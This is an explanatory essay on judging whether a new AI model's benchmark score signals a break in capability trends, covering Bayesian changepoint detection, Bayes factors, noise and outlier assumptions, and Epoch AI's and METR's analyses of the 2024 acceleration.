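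An analyst can use a reason for raising the hazard rate only if someone stated it before the score was known. In a review dated 8 May 2026, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for missing the possibility that AI would substantially accelerate AI research. That criticism is a legitimate reason to raise the hazard rate for Claude Fable 5, which was released in June, but it came a month too late to be one for Mythos Preview.

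The reasons available before a result can also point in both directions. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January 2026 update, predicts that the capability curve will bend further upwards once AI has roughly doubled the pace of companies' internal research. A reader commenting on the post predicts a slower period instead, because reinforcement learning, the training method behind much of the recent progress, already uses so much computing power that developers can't easily multiply it again. An analyst who had read both would have had reason to expect the rate of progress to change, but not much reason to expect it to increase.

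Published forecasts are better still because they include a date and a number. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. Globaia reports that in August 2026 even the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, saw less than a 4% chance of a pace as fast as the one METR reported in November. These forecasts are compatible because a small lasting speed-up can be likely while a doubling is very unlikely. A hazard rate therefore means little unless the analyst also says how large a change counts as a break.

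To turn a reason into a number, the analyst can average over whether the reason is right. As an illustration, suppose the ordinary rate is 4%, a new training method would raise it to 30% if the method is a real advance, and the analyst gives that a 25% chance:

$$0.25 \times 30\% + 0.75 \times 4\% = 10.5\%$$

The analyst then has to apply the same standard to every earlier release. Developers often announce new methods, and most of those releases have stayed near the trend. If 12 of the 23 records had a comparable reason for an increase, and the analyst gave each a hazard rate of 10%, the expected number of breaks among those 12 would be 1.2, more than the one break observed across all 23. With so few events, chance could explain the difference, but it suggests that most announcements should raise the hazard rate by less.

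### How the starting probability changes the verdict

The next table applies Bayes' rule to three priors, which are the chances of a break estimated before the score is known. A prior of 2% suits an analyst who thinks breaks are rarer than AI's short record suggests. A prior of 10% suits a release for which there was already a plausible reason to expect a break, and 30% requires a strong reason. The entries under each Bayes factor are the posteriors, the chances of a break once the score is known.

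| Prior | Bayes factor of 2 | Bayes factor of 10 | Bayes factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 17% | 67% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 92% |
| 30% | 46% | 81% | 98% |

The prior matters most in the middle column, where two analysts who agree about the evidence can put the probability of a break at 17% and 81%. With a Bayes factor of 2, none of the three priors makes a break more likely than not. With a Bayes factor of 100, all three do, although the lowest prior still leaves a one-in-three chance that the trend is intact.

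The odds of a break are even when the Bayes factor in its favor equals the prior odds against it, which are 49 for a prior of 2%, 9 for 10% and about 2.3 for 30%. For Mythos Preview, a prior between 5% and 10% seems reasonable. The lower figure is close to the historical frequency, and an analyst who already knew that the model belonged to a larger size tier could defend the higher one. With a 5% prior, a break is more probable than not only if the score is more than 19 times as probable with a break as without one. With a 10% prior, the threshold is 9 times.

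## Computing the probability of a break from one model

To find the Bayes factor for a score, the analyst must calculate how probable that score was under each hypothesis. The standard statistical method for this is Bayesian changepoint detection. A changepoint, or breakpoint, is the place in a sequence where the process behind the data changes.

### Where the method comes from

Chernoff and Zacks (1964), in *Estimating the Current Mean of a Normal Distribution*, wanted to track a moving object that occasionally changes direction. Older observations help average out noise, but those from before the last change are misleading. They simplified the problem to a series of noisy measurements whose mean usually stays constant but occasionally jumps, and looked for the best estimate of the current mean. Their approach also produced a test for a change, which gives later measurements more weight.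 Kander and Zacks, in *Test Procedures for Possible Changes in Parameters of Statistical Distributions*, report that for pass-or-fail data the test detects most shifts more reliably than an older test by E. S. Page.

Barry and Hartigan (1993) assume that the mean can change at any position in the series with the same small probability. Their method gives the probability of a change at each position, whereas a search like Bai and Perron's gives a list of dates. Erdman and Emerson (2007) implemented the method in the software *bcp*, which by default allows the prior probability of a change at each position to be anything up to 20%.

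Barry and Hartigan's method looks back over a complete series. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, wanted an answer that updates with every new observation, which is also what an analyst wants when models come out one at a time. (Fearnhead and Liu worked out the same kind of calculation independently, as *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) points out.)

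### Adams and MacKay's algorithm

The algorithm tracks the run length, which is the number of observations since the last changepoint. The true run length is unknown, so the algorithm keeps a probability for every possible value. When a new observation arrives, the algorithm updates these probabilities in five steps.

1. **Hazard rate.** The analyst supplies $H$, the chance that a segment ends after any given observation.
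2. **Predictive probability.** For each possible run length $r$, the algorithm uses only the last $r$ observations to predict the new one, and records how probable the actual value was. Call this $\pi_r$. If $r$ is zero, the new segment has no data yet, so the prediction comes entirely from the analyst's prior.
3. **Growth.** If the segment continues, the run length goes up by one. The weight of run length $r+1$ is $P(r)\,\pi_r\,(1-H)$.
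4. **Reset.** If the segment ends, the run length returns to zero. The weight of run length zero is the sum of $P(r)\,\pi_r\,H$ over all values of $r$.
5. **Normalisation.** The algorithm divides every weight by their total, so that they add up to 1.

The reset step uses the same $\pi_r$ as the growth step, so with a constant hazard rate the probability of run length zero is always exactly $H$, no matter how surprising the new observation is. In Adams and MacKay's convention, a run length of zero means that the *next* observation will start a new segment. A break just before the new model therefore shows up as a high probability of run length one.

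The algorithm also handles an unknown break date. It assigns a probability to every possible date and lowers the probability of dates that fit the data poorly. An analyst who instead searches for the best breakpoint has to correct for the search afterwards.

### From changing means to changing trends

Adams and MacKay assume that the data within a segment scatter around a fixed level. AI scores rise steadily, so their original algorithm would keep finding breaks even in a perfectly regular trend. *Multiple change-point analysis for linear regression models* (Loschi, Pontel and Cruz, 2010) fixes this problem in Barry and Hartigan's method by giving each segment its own regression line.

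A second assumption also fits AI badly. Adams and MacKay treat the parameters before and after a changepoint as independent, which would let a new trend start anywhere on the scale. Developers build on their previous models, so it makes more sense to keep the old line and add a departure from it. The residual is then

$$e = \delta + \gamma\,\Delta + \varepsilon$$

where $\delta$ is the size of a level shift in points, $\gamma$ is a change in slope in points per year, $\Delta$ is the number of years since the slope changed, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. With no break, $\delta$ and $\gamma$ are both zero. A level shift makes $\delta$ nonzero, and a slope change makes $\gamma$ nonzero.

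The analyst doesn't know how large a break would be, so each hypothesis needs a prior spread, the standard deviation of the sizes that seemed plausible before the score came out. If everything has a normal distribution centred on zero, the Bayes factor for a break is

$$\text{Bayes factor} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+w^2}}\;\exp\!\left[\frac{e^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}-\frac{1}{\sigma^2+w^2}\right)\right]$$

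Here $w$ is the spread that the break adds to the residual, and $\sigma$ is the noise, which should be the full prediction error, including uncertainty in the old trend line.

### One update worked through

As an illustration, take a residual of 5.8 points, as for Claude Mythos Preview, with noise of 3 points and a level shift with a prior spread of 6 points. Without a break, the residual has a standard deviation of 3, and the normal curve has a height of 0.0205 at 5.8. With a level shift, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{9+36} \approx 6.7$ and the height is 0.0409. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two heights, about 2. A prior of 10% then gives

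$$\frac{1}{9}\times 2.0 \approx 0.22, \quad\text{a probability of about } 18\%$$

The algorithm gives the same answer in more steps. Suppose eight models have come out, the hazard rate is 10%, and there are only two possibilities before the ninth score: the old trend continues (run length 8), or the ninth model starts a new segment (run length 0).

| Run length before the ninth score | Probability | Height of the curve at 5.8 | Run length after | Weight | Normalised |
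|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.0205 | 9 | 0.0166 | 74% |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.0409 | 1 | 0.0037 | 16% |
| Either | | | 0 | 0.0023 | 10% |

The 10% in the last row is the chance that the tenth model will start a new segment, so we exclude it when judging the ninth. Run length 1 has 16.3 of the remaining 90 points, which gives an 18% chance that the ninth model started a new segment.

A residual of 5.8 is nearly two standard deviations, but it produces a Bayes factor of only 2 because a level shift could have put the residual anywhere from roughly −13 to +13. A value close to 5.8 is therefore only about twice as likely under a level shift as under ordinary noise.

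### The noise estimate decides the answer

With noise of 1.5 points instead of 3, the same residual gives a Bayes factor of about 276, which raises the probability of a break from a prior of 10% to 97%. The table covers values between and beyond these, as well as a slope change, which the next subsection explains.

| Noise (points) | Bayes factor, level shift | Bayes factor, slope change | Probability of a level shift, from a 10% prior |
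|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 276 | 125 | 97% |
| 2 | 14 | 8.1 | 61% |
| 2.5 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 30% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 18% |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 11% |

The conclusion switches between trend continuation and a break at a noise level of about 2.1 points. It is sensitive to noise because the exponential contains the squared ratio of the residual to the noise, which quadruples when the noise is halved.

Nor can a better description of the break make up for noisy data. Imagine an analyst who somehow predicted a level shift of exactly 5.8 points. No hypothesis could fit the score better, and its Bayes factor would be

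$$\exp\!\left(\frac{5.8^2}{2\times 3^2}\right) \approx 6.5$$

With noise of 3 points, then, a 10% prior can't rise above 42%, whatever the analyst assumes about breaks.

Eight earlier models are too few to estimate the noise precisely. If their scatter around the line is 2 points, the 90% interval for the true scatter runs from about 1.4 to 3.8 points, which covers nearly the whole range in the table.

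An analyst who can't decide between two noise levels shouldn't average the Bayes factors. Suppose that 1.5 and 3 points seem equally likely. The average of 276 and 2 is 139, but the correct factor is about 4. The right procedure is to average the heights of the curves under each hypothesis first and divide afterwards:

$$\frac{(0.0416 + 0.0409)/2}{(0.00015 + 0.0205)/2} \approx 4.0$$

The score is also evidence about the noise. If there was no break, a residual of 5.8 is much more likely with noise of 3 points than with a lower level, so "no break" remains plausible because the noise may be high. The probability of a break rises from the 10% prior to 31%.

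The size of the prediction error matters for real scores too. Claude Fable 5's residual was 4.4 points. Its prediction error was 1.4 points before correcting for its less precise score, a step many analysts would leave out, and 2.1 points after. With a prior spread of 6 points again, the Bayes factor for a level shift is about 25 without the correction and 2.3 with it. A 10% prior probability of a shift rises to 73% or 21%, respectively.

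Even the measurement error of a top model depends on fine details of the index. In 2026 Epoch AI moved the ECI to a Bayesian model, which Alexander Barry describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026) as giving better-justified uncertainty estimates. The Bayesian model can't handle scores of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI first lowers them to 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on this choice. They could, because on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope, a model needs an ECI of about 178 for an expected score of 99.9%, but only about 167 for 99%. The effect on a model's overall ECI would be smaller, since the index combines many benchmarks, but it would be largest for the strongest models, which have the most scores of 100%.

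### One model barely separates a new slope from a level shift

Suppose instead that the slope changed two months before the new model came out, roughly the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and that the prior spread for the change is 15 points a year. In two months such a change adds a spread of

$$w = 15 \times \frac{2}{12} = 2.5 \text{ points}$$

to the residual. With noise of 3 points, the Bayes factor is about 1.7, compared with 2.0 for the level shift. If the analyst started with 5% for each kind of break, the level shift ends up at 9.2% and the slope change at 7.6%.

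Even this small difference comes from the two prior spreads, not from the shape of the data. If the slope change had a prior spread of 36 points a year, it would add 6 points in two months, just like the level shift, and the two Bayes factors would be identical. Both hypotheses predict the single residual through the same formula, so only how large a break of each kind the analyst expected can favour one of them.

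Cleaner data don't help much in separating a level shift from a slope change either. Only results from later models can do that. With noise of 1.5 points, the factors are 276 for a level shift and 125 for a slope change, so a break is very likely, but the level shift is only 2.2 times as well supported. It comes out ahead because a slope change would need to be about 35 points a year to explain the whole residual in two months, which is more than twice its prior spread. An analyst who considered such slope changes plausible would get a different answer.

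### Allowing for outliers

The normal distribution makes large errors extremely rare. With noise of 1.5 points, a residual of 5.8 should occur about once in 9,000 on-trend releases. Nobody knows AI benchmarks well enough to justify a number like that. An on-trend model could have a residual this large because its developer prepared it unusually well for the benchmarks in the index, or because the testing setup happened to suit it.

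Barry and Hartigan's method can't represent such a model, because it assumes normal noise. If one observation lies far from its neighbours, the method can only treat it as a separate segment, with a break on either side. This helps when short-lived changes are real. In Erdman and Emerson's simulations, the method recovered large, brief changes better than two rival methods. But it is a drawback for an analyst who wants to know whether progress has changed, because a single odd model would count as a break.

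Heavy-tailed noise fixes this by making large errors more likely. One option is the Student t distribution. With four degrees of freedom and a scale of 1.5 points, a residual of 5.8 should occur about once in 55 releases instead of once in 9,000. Another option is to assume that a small share of models are outliers, which keeps the arithmetic simple. In the table below, each model has a 5% chance of an extra one-off error with a standard deviation of 6 points.

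| Noise (points) | Kind of break | Bayes factor, normal noise | Bayes factor, with 5% outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Level shift | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 3 | Slope change | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | Level shift | 276 | 19 |
| 1.5 | Slope change | 125 | 9.0 |

Both factors fall because a large residual can now reasonably be explained without a break, by the model being an outlier. This hardly matters when the noise is 3 points, since ordinary noise could already explain the score, but it removes most of the evidence for a break when the noise is 1.5 points. With a 10% prior, the probability of a level shift then drops from 97% to 67%, and nearly all of the other 33% goes to the outlier explanation.

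In this setup, the factor for a level shift can't go much above 20 (1 divided by the 5% chance of an outlier) for any plausible residual. An outlier and a level shift of the same size predict the same score for the new model, so the analyst can't use that score to tell them apart and can only compare how common each is. A more extreme score or a more precise measurement wouldn't change this, but a second model would, because the model after an outlier should return to the old trend line.

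The 5% outlier rate is also an assumption. With noise of 1.5 points, the factor for a level shift is about 73 if outliers occur once in 100 releases and about 9.6 if they occur once in ten. All three rates seem defensible with data on so few models.

### The penalty on vague hypotheses

A wider prior spread favours a break up to a point, because it allows for bigger jumps. Beyond that point, widening it further counts against a break. The next table shows this for a residual of 5.8 points, noise of 3 and normal tails.

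| Prior spread of the level shift (points) | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.19 |

The probabilities a hypothesis assigns to all possible scores must sum to 100%, so a hypothesis that allows for jumps of 100 points in either direction assigns very little probability near 5.8. With a spread of 100 points, the score is about five times as probable without a break as with one, so an analyst who picks a huge spread to be open-minded ends up with evidence against a break.

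The Bayes factor applies this penalty automatically because it averages over all the break sizes the hypothesis allowed, including those that fit badly. With least squares, the analyst needs a separate rule to penalize the breakpoint's extra coefficients, because they ensure that the fit is never worse than a straight line.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which many analysts use to choose between trend lines, roughly approximates this calculation. It uses the best fit and applies a fixed penalty for each extra coefficient. With nine models, each penalty divides the likelihood ratio by $\sqrt{9} = 3$. The best-fitting level shift had a likelihood ratio of 6.5, so BIC gives 6.5 / 3 ≈ 2.2, close to the 2.0 from the full calculation. BIC is less reliable at noise of 1.5 points, where it gives 588 instead of 276, but both numbers favor a level shift.

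### Weaknesses, and how far one can repair them

The most obvious weakness is the shortage of data. Adams and MacKay demonstrated their algorithm on 4,050 measurements from the drilling of a well, assuming a change about once every 250 measurements. A developer's series may have only nine models. In *Product Partition Models for Change Point Problems*, Barry and Hartigan proved that, with suitable priors, the breaks can be located approximately given enough data, but this helps little when there is only one model after the suspected break.

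Defenders of Bayesian methods can argue that they are most useful with small samples, because they give a probability even when there is too little data for a statistically significant result. The UK's AI Security Institute designed its HiBayES framework for AI evaluations partly for cases with fewer than 20 data points. A Bayesian calculation on nine models is valid, but I think its value is limited, because the result depends mostly on the analyst's assumptions and will often be close to the prior.

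To test how much one can learn from a short series, Ho and colleagues simulated benchmark scores with a known acceleration. Their method, which isn't Bayesian, fits a line with one breakpoint and raises an alarm if the slope ratio passes a threshold. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of pace within two to three months if every model sped up. Noise had the largest effect, and raising it from 0.5 to 4 times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. When they simulated steady progress, the method still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average. Even if it detected every real acceleration, an alarm would have a Bayes factor of only 1 / 0.38 ≈ 2.6, which would raise a 10% prior to about 23%.

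Critics also object that the answer depends on the priors. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) treats the hazard rate as a setting that adjusts how sensitive detection is. *BLAST* (2025) recommends a constant hazard rate only when the analyst has no prior knowledge of how changes arise. An analyst can answer much of this objection by reporting the Bayes factor separately, so that readers can apply their own prior.

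The factor for a level shift depends much less on the prior spread than on the noise level. Halving or doubling the 6-point spread lowers the factor by less than 40% at either noise level, while halving the noise raises it more than a hundredfold. The effect of the assumed share of outliers is between these two.

An analyst may also want to consider only upward breaks. With noise of 3 points, this raises the factor from 2.0 to 3.8. But if the 10% prior covered breaks in both directions, upward breaks account for only 5 percentage points of it, and the probability of a break is still 18%.

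Unequal spacing is the easiest problem to fix. Adams and MacKay's algorithm moves forward one observation at a time, so a constant hazard rate gives the same chance of a break after two weeks as after six months. With a yearly rate of 0.29 instead, the chance is 4.7% for a two-month wait and 13.5% for a six-month wait. A Bayes factor of 2 raises these to 9% and 24%. For a slope change, the longer wait also gives the new slope more time to act, but at noise of 3 points this raises the Bayes factor only from 1.7 to 1.9.

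A harder problem is that the calculation compares only the hypotheses the analyst includes. Epoch AI acknowledges that a single breakpoint is a simple scenario and that real accelerations may be more continuous. If progress has been speeding up gradually and the analyst hasn't included that possibility, the residual from a straight line will look like evidence for a break.

### Has anyone applied the method to AI?

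Based on searches of papers and websites, nobody appears to have published a Bayesian changepoint analysis of AI capability trends. Several analyses come close. Epoch AI used BIC to choose between a straight line and a line with a breakpoint, and the LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* did the same for METR's time horizons. A commenter there found BIC somewhat arbitrary and suggested starting with subjective odds, such as 4 to 1 in favor of a straight line, and updating them with the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the marginal likelihoods. Nobody in the discussion calculated it.

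*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits a full Bayesian model to METR's task results. It tries four smooth curves for progress over time, but none with a breakpoint. The author concludes that "your priors rule here" because the curves fit about equally well but lead to very different forecasts.

Ho and colleagues call their detection method ad hoc and suggest borrowing better ones from the literature on time series and sequential testing. The calculation for a single new model is simple enough to do in a spreadsheet, so the main difficulty is getting a credible estimate of the noise. Part of that noise is uncertainty in each model's score, which Epoch AI's Bayesian index estimates without using release dates. The other part, how much models' true capabilities vary around the trend, still has to be estimated from the few models released so far.

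## Comparing straight, broken and curved trends: the acceleration of 2024

The acceleration of 2024 is the best-established break in AI capability trends. By the time Epoch AI measured it on the ECI, 11 record-setting models had come out after the estimated date of the break, whereas an analyst looking for a new break just after Claude Mythos Preview had only one. Those 11 models are fairly convincing evidence that the pace changed, but they leave a lot of doubt about when and why it changed, and whether the change was sudden.

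### A line with one bend

For its first study, Epoch AI extended the ECI back to December 2021 and kept the 17 models that set a record on release. It fitted two straight lines joined at a bend, tried 5,000 dates for the bend, and chose the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals, 8 April 2024. The best score rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, or 1.85 times as fast. Applied to METR's time horizons, the same method gave a bend in October 2024 and a speed-up of 40%.

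Epoch AI estimated the uncertainty in these numbers by refitting the line to resampled data. The 90% intervals were 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier slope, 13 to 18 for the later slope, and 1.3 to 3.1 for their ratio. The interval for the date the slope changed was March 2023 to August 2024.

The earlier slope is less certain than the later one. It rests on six records, four of them from before 2023, a period for which Epoch AI advises caution. The score of the first, DeepMind's Gopher, has an interval 27 points wide. The record rose by 14.6 points in the first three months of the data, almost two-thirds of the gain before the bend. Starting with GPT-3.5 in March 2022 would reduce the earlier pace to only about 4 points a year and so make the acceleration larger. Epoch AI found that its conclusions changed little without the models from before 2023.

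### How BIC charges for the bend

To check whether the bend was worth its extra coefficients, Epoch AI used BIC, which for least-squares fits is

$$\text{BIC} = n \ln\!\left(\frac{\text{RSS}}{n}\right) + k \ln n$$

Here $n$ is the number of models, RSS is the sum of squared residuals, and $k$ is the number of coefficients. A lower BIC is better. The straight line has two coefficients, and the broken line has four because it adds a bend date and a second slope.

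With 17 models, each coefficient adds $\ln 17 \approx 2.8$ to the BIC. The bend requires two more coefficients, so it improves the BIC only if it lowers the first term by more than 5.7, and it lowered that term by about 9.2. Epoch AI reports a BIC of 50.4 for the straight line and 47.0 for the broken one, a difference it converts to a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favor of the bend.

A Bayes factor of 5.7 is modest for the best-established break in the field. It still leads to a higher probability of a break here than it would for a single release, because a break somewhere in the series is more likely to begin with. For example, an analyst who gives each of 17 records a 2% chance of bringing a break starts with a 29% chance of at least one, and the Bayes factor raises that to 70%. BIC may slightly overstate the evidence for a break, because it doesn't account for the search over thousands of dates.

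### Why a closer fit can forecast worse

BIC is computed from the same data used to fit the curve, but a forecaster wants to predict the scores of future models. The curve that fits the old scores most closely is often not the best predictor of new ones.

Suppose a developer releases a model every two months for two years, 13 in all, on a perfectly steady trend, and each score has an error of 2 points. A quadratic curve will fit these scores at least as well as a straight line because some of the errors can be fitted as curvature, and extending the curve magnifies that mistake.

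| Forecast distance | Typical error of the straight line | Typical error of the quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 points | 3.3 points |
| 1 year | 1.9 points | 6.1 points |

If progress is accelerating, the straight line forecasts too low. But in this illustration, the quadratic gives better six-month forecasts only if the pace rises by more than about 3 points a year, every year. With a smaller acceleration, the straight line still forecasts better, even though progress is curved.

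### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's first study left out the possibility of a smooth acceleration. Its April 2026 study tried eight curves.

| Curve | Equation | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $a + bt$ | A constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A jump, a new pace, or both |
| Broken line | A straight line or one with a single bend, whichever has the lower BIC | A new pace from some date |
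| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | The pace rises, but by less each year |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | $a + b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p > 1$ | The pace rises in a way that depends on $p$ |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | The pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | The score becomes infinite at time $t_0$ |

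Epoch AI fitted all eight to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index of results on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning coding. It repeated the comparison for each way it selected and spaced the data. An exponential curve in the logarithm of the time horizon means that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

Epoch AI compared forecasts using expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the scores up to June 2024, predicted the later ones, and recorded the error. Then it added the next observation to the fit and repeated the process. The main measure was the error on all scores in the six months after each cut-off, a range that Epoch AI chose in advance.

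Epoch AI then tested whether the winning curve depended on a few data points by leaving out one observation (or one block of days) at a time. If another curve beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials, Epoch AI counted that curve among the best too.

Fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts on the three measures that showed an acceleration. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line forecast best, though the test's history may be too short to reveal a bend. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in recent training.

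In Epoch AI's September 2026 update, the ECI line for reasoning models rises 14 points a year and the other line rises 6. The reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. That gap equals about nine months of progress at the old pace. On this description, the 2024 break was both a level shift and a slope change.

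### What the comparison could not settle

Several other accelerating curves forecast about as well as the split on individual measures, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a growth rate. Testing more cut-off dates would not have helped much, because nearly all the forecasts cover the same episode. A curve that bends upward will forecast 2024 and 2025 well if progress sped up then, whether suddenly or gradually.

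Epoch AI also chose the split with hindsight. It tested how well its two lines forecast new scores, but it already knew that reasoning models were the group worth separating. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have drawn the second line, and one in September would have had only its first point, because the second reasoning model to set a record, o1, came out in December.

The later records help a little in choosing between a sudden break and a gradual acceleration. If the pace had been rising smoothly, it should have kept rising after 2024. In a quadratic fitted to the 13 reasoning records up to June 2026, the pace rises by 2.6 points a year each year, with a standard error of 2.5. A smooth climb from the old pace to the new one would need a rise of about 5.6. So the data fit a straight line after a sudden break, but they don't rule out a gradual acceleration.

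The data are much better at ruling out a one-off jump. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al.) raised the possibility that training models to act more independently had given a one-time boost, after which growth would slow. But the reasoning models' ECI scores kept rising by 14 points a year for 21 months.

### When the pace changed, and why

The trend bends in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models were released, which makes it harder to argue that they caused the acceleration. Their release came three weeks after the end of Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date of the bend.

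Part of the mismatch arises because Epoch AI's first study required the two halves of its trend line to meet. If progress jumps and also becomes faster, the new line meets the old one before the jump, so a continuous fit tends to put the bend too early. The two lines in the September 2026 study, extended backwards, meet in early February 2024.

The date of the bend is also less certain than the interval suggests. Refitting the first study's model with the bend at 12 September 2024 raises the sum of squared residuals from 138 to 159, which makes the scores only about three times less probable.

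One date in the data also looks wrong. The first study gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 and dated it to May 2024. Epoch AI later listed two versions, one from May with a score of 127.2 and one from September with 132.7, so the first study seems to have paired the September score with the May date. Removing that score and adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose score then becomes a record, moves the best date for the bend only slightly, to about mid-May.

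Non-reasoning models give better evidence that something changed before September. Their record rose by 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4 came out, from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, and by 11 points in the following year, to GPT-4.5. The single line that Epoch AI draws through all ten non-reasoning records, at 6 points a year, doesn't show this change. Progress among these models therefore seems to have sped up too, and several of the models behind the speedup came out before o1-preview.

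GPT-4 may account for some of this bend. It scored about 3 points above the non-reasoning line, so it may have been an unusually early advance that competitors needed a year to match. In that case, the flat year and the steep year after it are partly the result of one surprising model. However, a line through the nine later non-reasoning records, extended back to March 2023, would put GPT-4 at about 116, well below 120.8, the lower end of its 90% interval. An overestimate of GPT-4's score is therefore unlikely to explain the whole bend.

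The other candidate causes overlap in time, so the dates alone can't separate them. Epoch AI points out that within a few months, developers began to use more computing power when running models, more reinforcement learning in training, and long written reasoning. Kwa and colleagues suggested reinforcement learning that rewards a model for completing a task as a possible cause. Developers could have used that on models that did not yet reason at length, which would fit a bend in the spring of 2024.

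### A flaw that both measures could share

The agreement between the ECI and METR's time horizon is weaker evidence if newer, more sensitive tests raised both. Long tasks can be more sensitive than short ones because small improvements compound across steps. If a task has ten steps and a model must get every one right, raising its success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises its success rate on the whole task from 35% to 60%. On a test of single steps, the same improvement raises the score by only 5 percentage points.

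METR's original suite combined 66 tasks that take people 30 seconds or less with a set of much longer ones, so steady progress could look faster once models had moved on to the long tasks. In the ECI, each benchmark has its own slope, which should correct for differences in how sharply scores rise as models improve, but only if the assumed S-curve is roughly right. WeirdML, where all the scores come from one kind of test, shows no acceleration, which fits the objection that mixing different tests can make steady progress look faster.

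Kwa and colleagues provide some evidence that the join between short and long tasks can't be the whole explanation for the speed-up. In early work, they left out the short tasks and measured nine models from 2023 and 2024. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet added, the time horizon doubled about every six months. Among the 2024 models alone, it doubled about every three months, so the speed-up appears within the long tasks. But only two of the models came from 2023, which leaves little data for estimating the earlier pace.

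To settle the question, researchers need to run models from before and after 2024 on one set of similar tasks that is neither too hard for the old models nor too easy for the new ones. Few such benchmarks exist, and Epoch AI names this as the main limit on its analysis.

### Why recognition took more than a year

METR was cautious when it raised the possibility of an acceleration in March 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that the gap above the long-run trend persisted when they changed their methods, but was hard to distinguish from noise. They had less confidence in the recent trend because it was based on six models. Their main forecast therefore used the long-run trend and predicted that AI would reach a one-month time horizon in late 2029. The 2024–2025 trend gave a 50% probability that this would happen in 2027 or early 2028.

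The next published estimates came nine months later, in December 2025, when Ho and colleagues reported a bend in April 2024 and a slope ratio of 1.95. Their detection rule required a ratio of 2, so it narrowly missed the one widely accepted break in the data. Epoch AI's first study came out no earlier than 17 December 2025, the release date of the newest model in its table. That date is 20 months after the estimated bend and 15 months after the release of o1-preview.

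Some of this delay occurred because nobody could run the test on the ECI before Epoch AI built it. But an earlier index would have helped less than one might expect. The next table repeats Epoch AI's BIC comparison for a 2024 speed-up, using only the records available at each date. The last row is Epoch AI's own figure.

| Newest record | Records since April 2024 | Bayes factor for a speed-up |
|---|---|---|
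| o1, December 2024 | 5 | 0.4 |
| o3, April 2025 | 7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 9 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 11 | 5.7 |

When METR published in March 2025, this comparison still favored a straight line, and the best-fitting bend was then a slowdown in 2022. The evidence reached even odds a year after the estimated break, or seven months after the first reasoning models. That is much slower than the two to three months in Ho and colleagues' simulations of a doubling in pace. The table also somewhat overstates what an early analyst could have detected, because it uses scores that Epoch AI calculated in December 2025, with the benefit of later results.

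METR's caution in March 2025 therefore looks reasonable, even though the faster trend proved more accurate. o1 had beaten the previous record by 5.9 points after only three months, but a straight line was still the better choice with that score included.

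## Checking whether the model's inputs explain the jump

The 2024 acceleration had several possible causes that overlapped in time. After a single surprising model, the analyst can look for a cause more directly by checking whether the developer used unusually large inputs to build it. If an exceptionally large training run explains the whole residual, the forecast depends on how large the developer's next runs will be.

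### What goes into a new model

A one-off increase in one input can raise a model's score without changing the pace of later progress. For each input, the table shows the usual effect of such an increase and what would have to happen for the pace to change.

| Input | Effect of a one-off increase | What would make it a slope change |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Level shift, if compute resumes its old growth from the higher level | Compute keeps growing faster than before |
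| Model size | Level shift for the larger tier | Larger tiers keep arriving at shorter intervals |
| Reinforcement learning | Level shift | The developer keeps expanding it faster than the rest of training |
| Inference compute and test setup | Level shift, or a change in measurement if older models had the old setup | Each new model gets a larger allowance than the last |
| Training data | Level shift | Each model produces better data for the next |
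| Algorithmic advances | Level shift for each advance | Researchers find advances more often |
| AI help with research | Faster progress for as long as the help lasts | It already is one, and the slope rises further if the help keeps improving |

AI help with research differs from the other inputs because it affects how fast researchers improve everything else. A better training method might add 5 points once, while researchers who work 30% faster could find up to 30% more such methods every year. Anthropic expects a smaller effect in practice because research effort has diminishing returns. It thinks doubling the pace would take far more than twice the staff.

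The inputs overlap, so it is easy to count one cause twice. For example, a larger model usually takes more training compute. A distilled model also benefits from the compute used to train the larger model it learned from, so Ho and colleagues leave distilled models out of their estimates.

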